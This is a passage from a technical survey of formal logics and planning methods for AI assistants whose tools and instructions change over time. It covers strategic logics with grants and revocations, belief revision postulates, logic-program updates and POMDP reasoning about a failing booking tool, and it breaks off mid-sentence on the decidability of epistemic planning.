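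When there are many tools, ATL-D can take much less space than a model that puts the configuration in the state. It needs only one copy of the other facts, because its algorithm considers only the configurations that the formula's updates produce. However, the formula doesn't cover any other update, so it can express "whatever the operator withdraws next" only by listing every possibility. The number of transitions can also be large, because ATL-D requires an outcome for every joint action in every state, and n agents with k actions each have kⁿ joint actions.

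An operator may also want to know which change of tools would be enough to achieve a goal. Given a model, a state, a goal φ and a number n, the *bounded update existence problem* is to decide whether some sequence of grants and revocations of size at most n makes φ true. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed sequence can be checked in polynomial time, but there is no known polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a sequence when one exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm is possible. The proof encodes the problem of choosing truth values that make a logical formula true, using a one-agent model in which granting an action corresponds to choosing a variable's value. The problem is still NP-complete if only grants or only revocations are allowed.

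Galimullin and colleagues use the bound n to look for small changes, but n limits the length of the update, not the power it gives to the agents. For example, granting `send_mail` everywhere takes a shorter formula than granting it only after approval. An operator who wants the assistant to have only the access it needs must therefore include that requirement in the goal.

Model checking ATEL-D is complete for the class Δ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can also get immediate answers to questions in NP. The increase comes from uniform strategies. When agents know the current state, the algorithm can work backwards from the goal and treat each state separately. With uniform strategies, an agent's choice in one state also fixes its choice in every state it can't distinguish from that one, so the algorithm has to guess a whole strategy and then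 check it. Epistemic ATL without updates has the same complexity, so grants and revocations again don't increase it. The complexity of finding a sufficient update in ATEL-D is open.

### Revocation as a social law

Researchers studied restrictions on agents' actions well before ATL-D. A *social law* specifies which actions agents may take in which circumstances, so that the system as a whole achieves some goal. In 1995, Shoham and Tennenholtz posed the problem of finding such laws automatically. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) studies laws that permit a particular agent to take a particular action exactly where a specified condition is true. The condition can be any ATL formula, so it can refer to what agents are able to do. For example, a law could permit the assistant to call `send_mail` only where the user can still prevent delivery.

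ATL-D can express such a law by revoking the action in every state where the condition is false. Galimullin and colleagues prove that the law and the revocation make the same ATL goals true. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge took an earlier approach in which a law lists the forbidden states directly. ATL-D selects states by formulas, so it can reproduce these laws only if every state has a unique label.

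Galimullin and Kuijer show that finding a suitable law is NP-complete. This is the same complexity as for Shoham and Tennenholtz's simpler laws, even though Galimullin and Kuijer's laws can use ATL conditions and several laws can appear in one goal. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge look for the law that achieves the objective with the smallest change to the status quo, arguing that people are more likely to accept such a law. The size of the change seems a more useful measure than the length of an update for an operator who wants to disturb a working assistant as little as possible.

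The formal equivalence between laws and revocations does not account for whether the agent complies. In ATL-D, an instruction never to send mail without approval and a server that rejects unapproved calls correspond to the same revocation. The server makes the forbidden transitions impossible, but a language model may disregard the instruction. A proof about the revocation therefore applies to the instruction only if the model follows it.

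### Changing what actions do

*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB), which can change other parts of a concurrent game structure by relabelling a state, redirecting a transition or adding a state. Model checking is P-complete and the bounded search for an update is NP-complete, as in ATL-D. LAMB does not change which actions agents have, and it assumes that they know the current state.

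LAMB and ATEL-D suit different changes in the scheduling example. If the mail server breaks, `send_mail` is still available but no longer leads to a state where the user has received the mail, so the modeller needs LAMB to redirect the transition. LAMB can also add a state in which the assistant has booked a room, if the original model had none. To model the silent withdrawal of `send_mail`, the modeller must both redirect a transition and represent what the assistant knows, so neither logic is enough alone.

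In both logics, the formula specifies the changes. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) instead treats them as moves in a game on a graph. In each round, a player called the *demon* can remove edges and a player called the *angel* can add edges, each up to a cost limit. A *traveller* then moves along an edge of the new graph. The changes are permanent unless a later move reverses them.

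The main example is a computer system with a login page, an error state, a server and an administrative module. The security engineer is the demon and the user is the traveller. With a limit of 2 per round, the engineer can keep the user out of the administrative module forever by removing the edges that lead to it, unless the user is already there. Suppose the engineer has done this, the user is in the error state, and an accomplice now starts adding edges. The engineer can still protect the module if the accomplice's limit is 1, but not if it is 2.

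These logics can express "whatever the other player changes within this limit", which ATL-D can express only by listing the changes. This makes checking harder. It is PSPACE-complete if only the demon or only the angel acts, and if both act, Catta and colleagues show only that exponential space is enough. A demon acting alone eventually runs out of edges to remove, which limits how often the graph can change, but edges can reappear when an angel is also present. The edges have no action names, so withdrawing one tool may mean removing many edges, each with its own cost.

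An agent can also change its strategy while its tools stay the same. *Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic* (Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil, 2013) presents a logic in which an agent can refine or revoke its own strategy.

### Tools that the modeller did not foresee

In ATL-D, an update grants a "new" action by enabling a transition that is already in the model but disabled. In the oxygen-tank example, each of the two robots has one of three nonempty sets of actions in each of the three areas, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible availability functions. Grants and revocations can produce all of these, but no others. ATL-D therefore transforms its models, as DEL does, but the modeller decides in advance which models can result, as in a fixed-run model. Before the operator can grant `book_room`, the modeller must have specified where it leads from every state for each combination of the other agents'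 actions.

Galimullin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave brand-new actions for future research. They cite earlier work by Galimullin and Ågotnes in which an agent can receive a new "dictatorial" action, which forces an outcome whatever the other agents do. That work covers only statements about the next state, and few real tools can force an outcome. For example, an attempt to book a room may fail because another assistant books it at the same moment.

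An MCP server's description of a new tool does not specify the tool's effects in every state. Someone has to translate the description into transitions before anyone can use these logics to work out what the assistant can do with the tool.

The assistant itself may also lack the vocabulary. In the earlier MCP example, the assistant does not learn of `book_room` until the client next fetches the tool list. Calling it uncertain about whether it has `book_room` before then would be misleading, because an uncertain agent considers both possibilities and this assistant has considered neither.

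Fagin and Halpern's 1988 logic of awareness represents the difference by giving each agent, at each world, a set of formulas it is aware of. An agent *implicitly* knows φ if φ is true in every world it considers possible, and *explicitly* knows φ if it is also aware of φ. In one common version, an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every basic statement in it. Suppose has(assistant, `book_room`) is a basic statement that is true in every world the assistant considers possible. Before the fetch, the assistant knows this implicitly but not explicitly, because it isn't aware of the statement. It also doesn't explicitly know that it lacks this explicit knowledge, because the formula for that contains the same statement.

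An event can make an agent aware of something by adding a basic statement to the agent's vocabulary, without deleting any worlds or links. When the client fetches the list and passes it on, the assistant's implicit knowledge of `book_room` becomes explicit. A modeller could combine this with ATL-D by restricting an agent's strategies to actions it is aware of. Otherwise, ⟨⟨assistant⟩⟩ next booked may become true as soon as the operator grants the tool, before the assistant can choose it.

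An assistant may also suspect that the server has tools it has never heard of. The basic logic of awareness cannot express this suspicion because it has no formula meaning "there is some statement that I am not aware of". Adding quantifiers over formulas would allow the logic to express the suspicion, but not what the unknown tools do.

Awareness sets describe gaps in the agent's vocabulary, using a language the modeller has already fixed. To represent an assistant that has never heard of `book_room`, the modeller must include `book_room` in that language. If the modeller hasn't heard of it either, someone has to extend the set of actions and the transition function when the tool arrives, and no formula in the original language describes that extension.

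## What happens to beliefs and instructions that new ones contradict?

An assistant that doesn't suspect its `send_mail` permission has been withdrawn has excluded the actual world. A truthful announcement that the permission is gone then leaves it with no world it considers possible, so its beliefs become inconsistent. Product update can't repair this, because it never restores a missing link between worlds. To recover, the assistant has to start considering a world it had excluded.

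In *Dynamic Epistemic Logics*, van Eijck lets events change an agent's links as well as the facts. In one such event, an agent realises that it may have missed something, and it then considers possible every world connected to the actual one by a chain of its links, followed in either direction. The assistant has a link from the world without the permission to the world with it, so after this event it considers both possible, and the operator's announcement then deletes the wrong one. However, the assistant also gives up any other belief that is false in any of the connected worlds, and it needs a reason to start doubting before the announcement arrives.

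### What belief revision requires

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson asked in 1985 how a rational agent should accept information that contradicts its beliefs. Their theory, known as AGM, is still the dominant one according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). It represents what an agent believes as a set K of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. *Expansion*, written K + p, adds p and whatever follows, and removes nothing. If K contains ¬p, the expanded set contains every sentence. *Revision*, written K ∗ p, has to satisfy eight postulates:

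- *Closure*: K ∗ p contains all its logical consequences.
- *Success*: K ∗ p contains p.
- *Inclusion*: K ∗ p contains nothing that is missing from K + p.
- *Vacuity*: if K does not contain ¬p, then K ∗ p = K + p.
- *Consistency*: K ∗ p is consistent if p is.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.
- *Superexpansion*: K ∗ (p ∧ q) contains nothing that is missing from (K ∗ p) + q.
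- *Subexpansion*: if K ∗ p does not contain ¬q, then K ∗ (p ∧ q) contains everything in (K ∗ p) + q.

The postulates don't always determine which beliefs the assistant should give up. For example, suppose it believes that it has permission to send mail, that the server works, and that a permitted call to a working server succeeds. If a call then fails, the assistant has to give up at least one of these beliefs, but it could be any of them.

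Success can fail when a message is about the agent's own beliefs. After the operator says, "`send_mail` is gone and you don't know it," the assistant can't consistently believe that the whole sentence is true now, but it can believe that the sentence was true just before the operator spoke. The encyclopedia article *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls revising beliefs about that earlier moment *static* belief change, which satisfies Success. *Dynamic* belief change concerns the situation after the message, including the agent's new beliefs, and doesn't always satisfy Success.

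### Was the belief wrong, or has the world changed?

In 1991, Katsuno and Mendelzon pointed out that AGM covers learning more about an unchanged world. They called this *revision* and contrasted it with *update*, which adjusts beliefs to match changes in the world. Update needs different postulates because a change can happen in any of the worlds the agent considers possible.

Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one of two places, the room or the studio, is free for a meeting, but not which one. It then receives the message "the room is not free".

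| Before the message | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|
| Room free, studio taken | Ruled out | Room taken, studio taken |
| Room taken, studio free | Room taken, studio free | Room taken, studio free |
| Does the assistant believe the studio is free? | Yes | No |

If the message describes how things were all along, the assistant can rule out the world in which the room is free and book the studio. If it reports that someone has just taken the room, the studio may have been taken already. Katsuno and Mendelzon's update takes each possible world separately, finds the most similar worlds in which the message is true, and combines the results. Revision instead selects the worlds in which the message is true that are closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole. Update therefore violates Vacuity, because the assistant did not believe that the room was free, yet it does not conclude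 that the studio is free, as it would under expansion.

DEL can represent this message either as a public announcement that the room is taken, which corresponds to revision, or as a public event that makes it taken, which corresponds to update. Openly withdrawing the permission a second time, as in the earlier example, is also an update, which is why it worked without the assistant having to consider a new world. But update can't repair inconsistent beliefs, because an agent that considers no world possible has nothing to update.

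The message alone often isn't enough to determine which reading is right. An MCP client that fetches a tool list without `send_mail` learns that the tool is unavailable now, but not when it disappeared. The difference matters if the assistant needs to know whether an email it tried to send ten minutes ago went out. A timestamp for the withdrawal would show which reading is right.

### Ranking worlds by plausibility

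When an agent learns that one of its beliefs is false, it needs a way to decide what to believe instead. A *plausibility model* provides this by ranking the worlds that each agent considers possible. An agent *believes* whatever is true in all its most plausible worlds, and it knows whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. It believes ψ *conditional on* φ if ψ is true in the most plausible worlds where φ is true. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* presents Baltag and Smets's version, in which an agent can compare any two worlds it considers possible, and every non-empty set of worlds has a most plausible member.

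Events can have plausibilities too. Suppose the assistant considers `nothing` more plausible than `withdraw`, instead of excluding `withdraw`. Baltag and Smets rank the new worlds by their events first and use the old ranking only when the events are equally plausible. With postconditions added, the silent withdrawal leaves the assistant believing it still has permission. But the world without the permission remains in the model at a lower rank. When the operator announces the truth, that world becomes the most plausible one left, and the assistant's beliefs stay consistent.

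An agent can also respond to a message by reordering worlds without deleting any, so that it can change its mind again if the message turns out to be wrong. *Radical* reordering, also called lexicographic, places every world where the message is true above every world where it is false and otherwise keeps the old order. *Conservative* reordering takes the most plausible worlds where the message is true and moves only those to the top. The table applies both kinds of reordering to the message that `send_mail` was withdrawn before the task began.

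| Rank | Before | Radical | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted, room free | Withdrawn, room free | Withdrawn, room free |
| 2 | Permitted, room taken | Withdrawn, room taken | Permitted, room free |
| 3 | Withdrawn, room free | Permitted, room free | Permitted, room taken |
| 4 | Withdrawn, room taken | Permitted, room taken | Withdrawn, room taken |

Both methods give the assistant the same beliefs at first. A message then tells it that the room was taken all along. After radical reordering, the most plausible world with a taken room is one where the permission is gone, so the assistant still believes that it may not send mail. After conservative reordering, the most plausible such world is one where the permission is in force, so the assistant returns to its old belief that it may send mail, even though the message was about the room.

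Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for repeated revision in 1997, since AGM hardly constrains how one revision affects the next:

- *DP1*: if q implies p, revising by p and then q gives the same beliefs as revising by q alone.
- *DP2*: the same holds if q implies ¬p.
- *DP3*: if revising by q alone would lead to belief in p, so does revising by p and then q.
- *DP4*: if revising by q alone would not lead to belief in ¬p, neither does revising by p and then q.

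Both reorderings satisfy all four postulates, so the postulates don't prevent the revival. A stronger postulate, *Independence*, requires an agent that has learned p to keep believing it after learning q, unless learning q alone would have made it believe ¬p. Radical reordering satisfies Independence, but conservative reordering does not. Independence doesn't cover the case in the table, because under the original ranking, learning only "the room is taken" would have left the assistant believing it had permission.

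Radical reordering seems right for an operator's message about permissions, because the message should stay in force when unrelated news arrives. It is riskier when the source may be mistaken, because a single message changes the rank of every world. A ranking also lacks the probabilities a planner needs to weigh how likely a change is against how bad a mistake would be.

### Revising one agent's beliefs among several

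AGM deals with a single agent. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates to a single epistemic model that represents the beliefs of several agents. A revision makes one agent believe a statement about the facts. The postulates that compare beliefs before and after a revision cover only *first-degree* beliefs, meaning each agent's beliefs about the facts, so they place almost no limits on how a revision changes agents' beliefs about one another. The paper splits the consistency postulate into two, one requiring that the revised agent end up with consistent beliefs and the other that no other agent lose consistency as a result.

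The paper's first operator, *full-meet revision*, expands the model if the new statement does not contradict the agent's beliefs. If it does, the operator replaces the whole model with one in which no agent believes anything about the facts beyond logical truths, and then adds the new belief. Thielscher and Son prove that full-meet revision satisfies all their AGM postulates, as well as DP1, DP3 and DP4, but not DP2 or Independence. Suppose one assistant wrongly believes that it may send mail, and another believes that Tuesday is free. Correcting the first assistant's belief makes the second lose its belief about Tuesday. An operator can therefore satisfy every AGM postulate and still be useless in practice, and Thielscher and Son consider this one too drastic.

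The paper also proposes two operators based on event models, which do not change the other agents' first-degree beliefs. The first removes worlds if the agent considers the new statement possible. Otherwise it rewrites every world the agent considers possible so that the statement becomes true, changing as little as necessary. The paper claims that this operator satisfies the AGM postulates and DP3, and that it satisfies the other postulates for repeated revision under extra conditions. The second operator always rewrites worlds. According to the paper's last theorem, it satisfies every postulate, but the discussion that follows describes the operators as satisfying "most but not all of them".

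Small examples count against both claims. Always rewriting is Katsuno and Mendelzon's update, and it violates Vacuity. In the room and studio example, it turns "room free, studio taken" into "room taken, studio taken". The other operator violates Subexpansion. Suppose the assistant believes that it lacks permission to send mail, and that the room and the studio are either both free or both taken. If it revises by "I have permission" and then expands by "the room is free", it concludes that the studio is free. If it revises by both statements at once, the operator rewrites the world where both are taken into one where only the studio is taken. The assistant then draws no conclusion about the studio, although Subexpansion requires it to conclude that the studio is free.

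These examples do not affect the proof for full-meet revision. Thielscher and Son's models contain no plausibility ranking, so they don't specify which old beliefs an agent should prefer to keep. Thielscher and Son suggest that such a ranking may be necessary to satisfy the postulates for repeated revision.

### A new instruction as a change of preference

A command such as "confirm by mail" is neither true nor false, so an agent can't use it to revise its beliefs. Two commands conflict when an agent can't follow both. In 2007, van Benthem and Liu proposed treating a command or suggestion as a change in what the agent prefers. In their models, each world has links to the worlds that are at least as good. As van Eijck defines it, their *suggestive upgrade* with φ deletes all links from worlds where φ is true to worlds where φ is false. If a world where φ is true and a world where φ is false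 were equally good, the first is now strictly better.

In the scheduling example, suppose the assistant at first considers its three possible outcomes equally good: it mails without asking, it asks and then mails, or it sends no mail.

1. "Confirm by mail" is an upgrade with "the assistant has mailed". It makes both outcomes with a mail better than the one without.
2. "Ask the user before confirming" is an upgrade with "the assistant has not mailed without asking". It makes asking and then mailing better than mailing without asking.
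3. The same upgrade deletes the link from sending no mail to mailing without asking. The earlier upgrade had already deleted the link in the other direction, so neither outcome is now at least as good as the other.

The assistant should therefore ask and then mail. But if it can't reach the user, its preferences don't determine whether it should mail anyway or wait, and the operator presumably wanted it to wait. A radical reordering of preferences would make it wait, because it ranks every outcome that complies with the new instruction above every outcome that doesn't.

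Neither method cancels the old instruction. Asking and then mailing is still better than sending no mail, even if the operator meant to abolish confirmation by mail. The current preferences don't record which links earlier upgrades deleted, so the modeller can't recover them from the preferences alone. To replace an instruction completely, the modeller has to store the list of instructions, remove the old one, and apply the rest to the original preferences.

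### Later rules that override earlier ones

Instructions can also be rules in a logic program. The rule `mail ← agreed` means "mail if the participants have agreed", and `not` in a condition means that the program gives no reason to accept a statement. *Dynamic logic programming*, which Alferes and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, gives a meaning to a sequence of such programs, in which each later program updates the earlier ones. To test whether a set M of statements is an acceptable outcome:

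1. Discard every rule whose conclusion contradicts the conclusion of a rule in a later program, if M satisfies the later rule's conditions.
2. Assume that a statement is false if no rule for it has conditions that M satisfies.
3. Derive everything that follows from these assumptions and the remaining rules. M is acceptable if the true statements among the results are exactly those in M.

The assistant's first program contains `mail ← agreed`. The operator adds a second program with the rules `ask ← agreed, not approved` and `not mail ← not approved`. Once the participants agree, the second program overrides the first until the user approves, so the assistant asks and does not mail. When the user approves, neither new rule applies, so the old rule takes effect again and the assistant mails. The operator wants this if the assistant should still confirm by mail. If the operator has withdrawn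 `send_mail`, the old rule calls for a tool the assistant no longer has, and the operator should have added an unconditional `not mail`.

Dynamic logic programming updates the rules and not only their conclusions, which affects what else changes when a fact is removed. Suppose the participants agree, and then one of them pulls out before the assistant has acted. An approach that changes as few facts as possible would remove `agreed` but leave `mail` true, even though `agreed` was the only reason for it. In dynamic logic programming, `mail` becomes false because nothing supports it any more.

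The definition above has a flaw: an update that adds no information can change which outcomes are acceptable. For example, a program containing `in_room ← not online`, `online ← not in_room`, `mail ← in_room` and an unconditional `not mail` has only one acceptable outcome, an online meeting, because a meeting in the room would lead to a contradiction. Adding the empty rule `mail ← mail` in an update makes a meeting in the room with a mail acceptable, because the new rule overrides `not mail` in any outcome that already includes the mail. Alferes, Banti and colleagues later refined the definition to exclude such cases.

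In *Using Methods of Declarative Logic Programming for Intelligent Information Agents*, Eiter, Fink and colleagues survey this approach and its alternatives for agents that search several information sources and have to update what they know about the available services. They found that no available method met all the needs of such agents. They also cover an extension called LUPS, a language for specifying updates. LUPS has a command for retracting a rule, so the operator can remove `mail ← agreed` instead of overriding it.

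### The context of a language-model agent

A language model receives instructions as text, and nothing in that text guarantees that a later instruction overrides an earlier one. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) describes agents by how they assemble this text. In its *Structural Context Model*, a context is a sequence of items, each with a role that shows who wrote it. A *context pattern* is a function that produces items. For example, the memory of a simple chatbot is the pattern that joins all earlier inputs and outputs in order. The language model is a function from a context to a response, and the formalism doesn't describe how that function works.

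This notation can distinguish two ways of changing the assistant's instruction. The client may add "ask the user before confirming" to the end of a context that still contains "confirm by mail", or it may replace the old text. In a logic program, the rules for conflicts determine what follows in each case. In the Structural Context Model, the two contexts are different inputs, and the language model must be run to find out what it does with them.

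Jia and colleagues also measure how much each piece of text shifts the meaning of a prompt. They feed successively longer beginnings of the prompt to an embedding model, which turns each into a vector, and measure the distance between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. They use large changes to divide the prompt into parts that other agents can reuse. The vectors come from a separate model, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens inside the agent's model. A large shift after the new instruction would not show that the assistant will ask the user. The paper's four propositions relate these distances to properties such as redundancy and independence of order, but none concerns the agent's actions. Two of them hold only up to a tolerance that the user chooses.

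The experiments measured how often six agents solved a puzzle in which a monkey has to stack boxes to reach a banana. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of 15 versions. On the hardest version, the best of the new designs succeeded in 32% of attempts, compared with 18% for ReAct, a widely used design that reasons before every action. The improvement of up to 32 percentage points reported in the abstract is relative to two agents that never succeeded.

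In some versions of the task, boxes may collapse when the monkey climbs on them, so what the agent has learnt about their height may no longer be true. On the medium version of this task, an agent that reasons on demand succeeded in 82% of attempts, while the same design with a tool for keeping notes succeeded in 47%. Adding a planning tool to the design with notes raised its success rate to 67%, still below that of the agent without notes. Jia and colleagues attribute the weakness of the design with notes partly to outdated notes that the agent didn't correct or delete in time, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

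## How can an agent plan when its actions and surroundings may change?

An assistant whose beliefs are up to date still has to decide what to do next. Suppose a call to `book_room` returns an error. The assistant could call it again, look for another tool or ask the user, and the best choice depends on why the call failed. The four general approaches to this problem differ mainly in what the modeller has to supply in advance.

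| Approach | What the modeller supplies in advance | What happens when `book_room` fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | The current effects of each action, and a way to notice unexpected results | A planner computes a new plan from the current state |
| Contingent plan | Every result that each action may have | The agent follows the branch prepared for a failure |
| Policy over hidden modes | The tool's possible modes, its behaviour in each, and the probabilities | The agent lowers its probability that the tool works, and acts on the new value |
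| Learning the action model | The facts that may matter, and some chance to observe them | The agent revises its description of what the tool does |

### Replanning and contingent plans

A replanning agent follows a plan until a result differs from the prediction, then computes a new plan from the state it has reached. FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan described in 2007, does this for actions with random effects. It replaces each such action with actions that each have a single outcome, then passes them to a planner that ignores probability. This simple method won the probabilistic part of the 2004 planning competition.

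An agent can replan without a list of possible changes, but something in its input must change for the planner to produce a different plan. If a failed call leaves the state as it was and the model still lists `book_room` as working, the planner gets the same problem again and returns the same plan. The agent can avoid this loop by deleting the tool from its model, though that is premature if the fault was temporary. Replanning can also come too late, since a new plan cannot unsend the room number if the assistant has already mailed it to everyone.

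A *contingent plan* is a tree that specifies the next action for each result, such as "call `book_room`; if it fails, call it again; if that fails too, ask the user". The modeller can check every branch before the agent starts. A plan that depends on k results with two possibilities each may need 2ᵏ branches, although loops can shorten it. For example, "call `book_room` until it succeeds" always reaches the goal if every call has at least some fixed chance of success. To decide whether to stop after two calls or ten, the agent needs the probabilities of the possible results as well as a list of them.

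### Markov decision processes and hidden modes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds probabilities and rewards to a transition system. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability P(t | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state t, and a reward R(s, a). The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

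V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₜ P(t | s, a) V(t)],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The process is *stationary* if P and R are the same at every step.

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation o instead of seeing the state. The model then specifies P(t, o | s, a), the probability that the next state is t and the observation is o. The agent keeps a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

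b′(t) = Σₛ b(s) P(t, o | s, a) / Pr(o | b, a).

The denominator is the total probability of the observation, so the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for future decisions, so a policy can depend on the belief alone.

If a tool breaks partway through a task, P changes over time. The modeller can make the process stationary again by including the cause of the change in the state. The full state is then a pair (x, m), where x describes the meeting and m is the *mode* of the environment. In each mode, fixed probabilities Pₘ describe what actions do, and fixed probabilities Q(m′ | m) describe how the mode changes. The combined process is stationary, but the agent cannot see m, so the process is a POMDP. Choi, Yeung and Zhang studied such *hidden-mode* processes around 2000. A hidden-mode process is a fixed-run model with probabilities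 added.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes unreliable tools in a similar way. Reliable tools follow probabilities P₀ and faulty ones follow P_h, and the agent can't directly observe which kind of fault it faces. The damage to a fixed policy π is its value under P₀ minus its value under P_h. A policy that is best under P₀ may be poor under P_h.

Hidden modes make planning much harder. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. Practical planners approximate the best policy or plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

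### When `book_room` keeps failing

Suppose the tool `book_room` has two modes, working and broken. A call succeeds with probability 0.9 if the tool is working and 0.1 if it is broken. Between calls, a working tool breaks with probability 0.05, and a broken one never recovers. At the first call, the assistant believes with probability 0.95 that the tool is working.

The first call can fail in two ways. The tool is sound and the call fails anyway with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the tool is broken and the call fails with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. After a failure, the probability that the tool is sound is therefore

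0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68.

Before the second call, the tool may break, which lowers this to 0.95 × 0.679 ≈ 0.645. If the second call fails as well, the probability becomes

(0.645 × 0.1) / (0.645 × 0.1 + 0.355 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17.

After the first failure, the assistant is still fairly confident that the tool is sound, because even a sound tool fails one time in ten. A sound tool is much less likely to fail twice in a row. An epistemic model without probabilities could not represent this difference, since both modes remain possible after any number of failures.

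To choose an action, the assistant also needs to know how long each action takes. Suppose each call takes one minute, and asking the user to book the room takes four minutes and always works. If the tool is sound with probability b, a call succeeds with probability p = 0.1 + 0.8b. Making one more call and asking only if it fails takes 1 + 4(1 − p) minutes on average. This is less than four minutes when p is above 0.25, which means b is above 0.1875. Every failure lowers b, so looking one call ahead is enough to find the best policy.

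| | Probability that the tool is sound | Probability that a call succeeds | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.86 | Call `book_room` |
| After one failure | 0.645 | 0.62 | Call again |
| After two failures | 0.159 | 0.23 | Ask the user |

The table includes the chance that the tool breaks before the next call. This policy takes 1.36 minutes on average, compared with 1.56 for asking the user after the first failure and 1.60 for calling until the tool works. These averages differ little, but an assistant that keeps calling after two failures will need another 8.6 minutes on average. An assistant whose model has no modes, only a constant success rate of 0.86, would keep calling because a failure doesn't change its estimate of whether the next call will work.

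The best policy here is still the contingent plan with two calls, but the number of calls now follows from the probabilities and the time each action takes. If asking the user took ten minutes or more, the assistant should never ask, because even a broken tool works once in ten calls on average.

### Unlisted modes and endless drift

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Suppose the developer has renamed a parameter of `book_room`, so every call with the old name fails. The model contains only the modes "sound" and "broken", so the assistant becomes almost certain that the tool is broken and asks the user, although one corrected call would have booked the room. The modeller can add a third mode for "something else", but must specify how actions work in that mode before a planner can use it.

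A tool's success rate may instead drift gradually through values that no short list of modes covers. If the drift follows a known law, the modeller can include the success rate in the state, but if the law also changes, there are no fixed probabilities Q. In principle, adding the time to the state makes any process stationary. But then no state occurs twice in a run, so without further assumptions the agent can't learn anything about the next moment from its experience of this one.

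An agent can still have a guarantee if changes are rare enough. *Regret* is the total reward an agent misses compared with one that always knows the current process and follows its best policy. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved a bound on regret in 2010 for a process that changes at most ℓ times in T steps, under these assumptions:

- The sets of states and actions are finite and never change, and the agent can observe the current state.
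- The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.
- In every version of the process, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it chooses suitable actions.
- The algorithm receives the number ℓ in advance.

Their algorithm forgets everything and starts learning afresh at scheduled times. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most a constant times

ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) D |S| √(|A| log(T/δ)).

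We can derive the exponents by dividing the T steps into k equal blocks and ignoring the other factors. An agent learning an unchanging process for T/k steps loses about √(T/k) in reward, so over k blocks it loses about √(kT). At most ℓ blocks contain a change, and the agent may lose all the reward in those, for a total of up to ℓT/k. The two losses are equal when k = ℓ^(2/3) T^(1/3), and each is then ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3).

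The bound on the average loss per step is therefore proportional to (ℓ/T)^(1/3), apart from the logarithm. If the number of changes is fixed, running for eight times as many steps roughly halves it. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, ℓ grows in proportion to T and the bound stops shrinking. The first assumption excludes tools that nobody foresaw, so the theorem covers a change in how `book_room` behaves but not the addition of `book_room` itself. The third excludes irreversible actions, such as sending mail.

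### Planning to know something

In the calculation, the assistant learned about the tool as a by-product of trying to book a room, but an agent's goal can also be to gain information. In *epistemic planning*, the initial situation is an epistemic model, the actions are event models, and the goal is a formula that may describe what agents know. A plan is a sequence of actions whose product updates lead to a model in which the goal is true.

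Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether `send_mail` is available, and its goal is to find out. Fetching the tool list is an action with two possible events, one that can occur only if the tool is available and one that can occur only if it isn't. The assistant can tell which event occurred, so it then knows whether the tool is available. A planner that tracks only facts about the world would have no reason to choose this action, because fetching the list changes none of those facts.

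A goal can also require that an agent not learn something. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig, 2019) gives an example with three agents, four rooms in a row and a box of unknown colour. The first two agents should learn the colour, and the first should know both that the second has learned it and that the third has not. An announcement can be heard only in the room where it is made and the rooms next to it. The first agent can meet the goal by going to the box, looking at it and announcing the colour there, because the third agent is too far away to hear.

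An ordinary event model describes an action on particular objects, so stacking any of n blocks on any other takes n² − n models. Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues add variables for objects and agents so that a single schema covers all of these. For example, the schema "tell assistant x that tool y is gone" would cover every assistant and every tool.

### Why no algorithm solves every epistemic planning problem

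Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that epistemic planning with several agents is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. A program that tries all plans in order of length will eventually find one if it exists, but may search forever if there is none.

The search may never end because epistemic models can keep growing. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) point out in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that the same combination of true and false basic statements can occur at many worlds in one model, which differ only in what the agents believe about one another. The number of worlds is therefore not limited to the 2ⁿ combinations possible with n basic statements, and a longer plan can always reach a larger model.

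This growth is enough to simulate a computer. In a later proof by Aucher and Bolander (2013), the model stores numbers as the lengths of chains of worlds. Some event models lengthen or shorten a chain by one, and others have preconditions about the agents' beliefs that test whether a chain has length zero. Two chains used as counters in this way are enough to run any program. If the goal is that the program has halted, an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

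The problem becomes decidable if the modeller restricts the agents or the actions:

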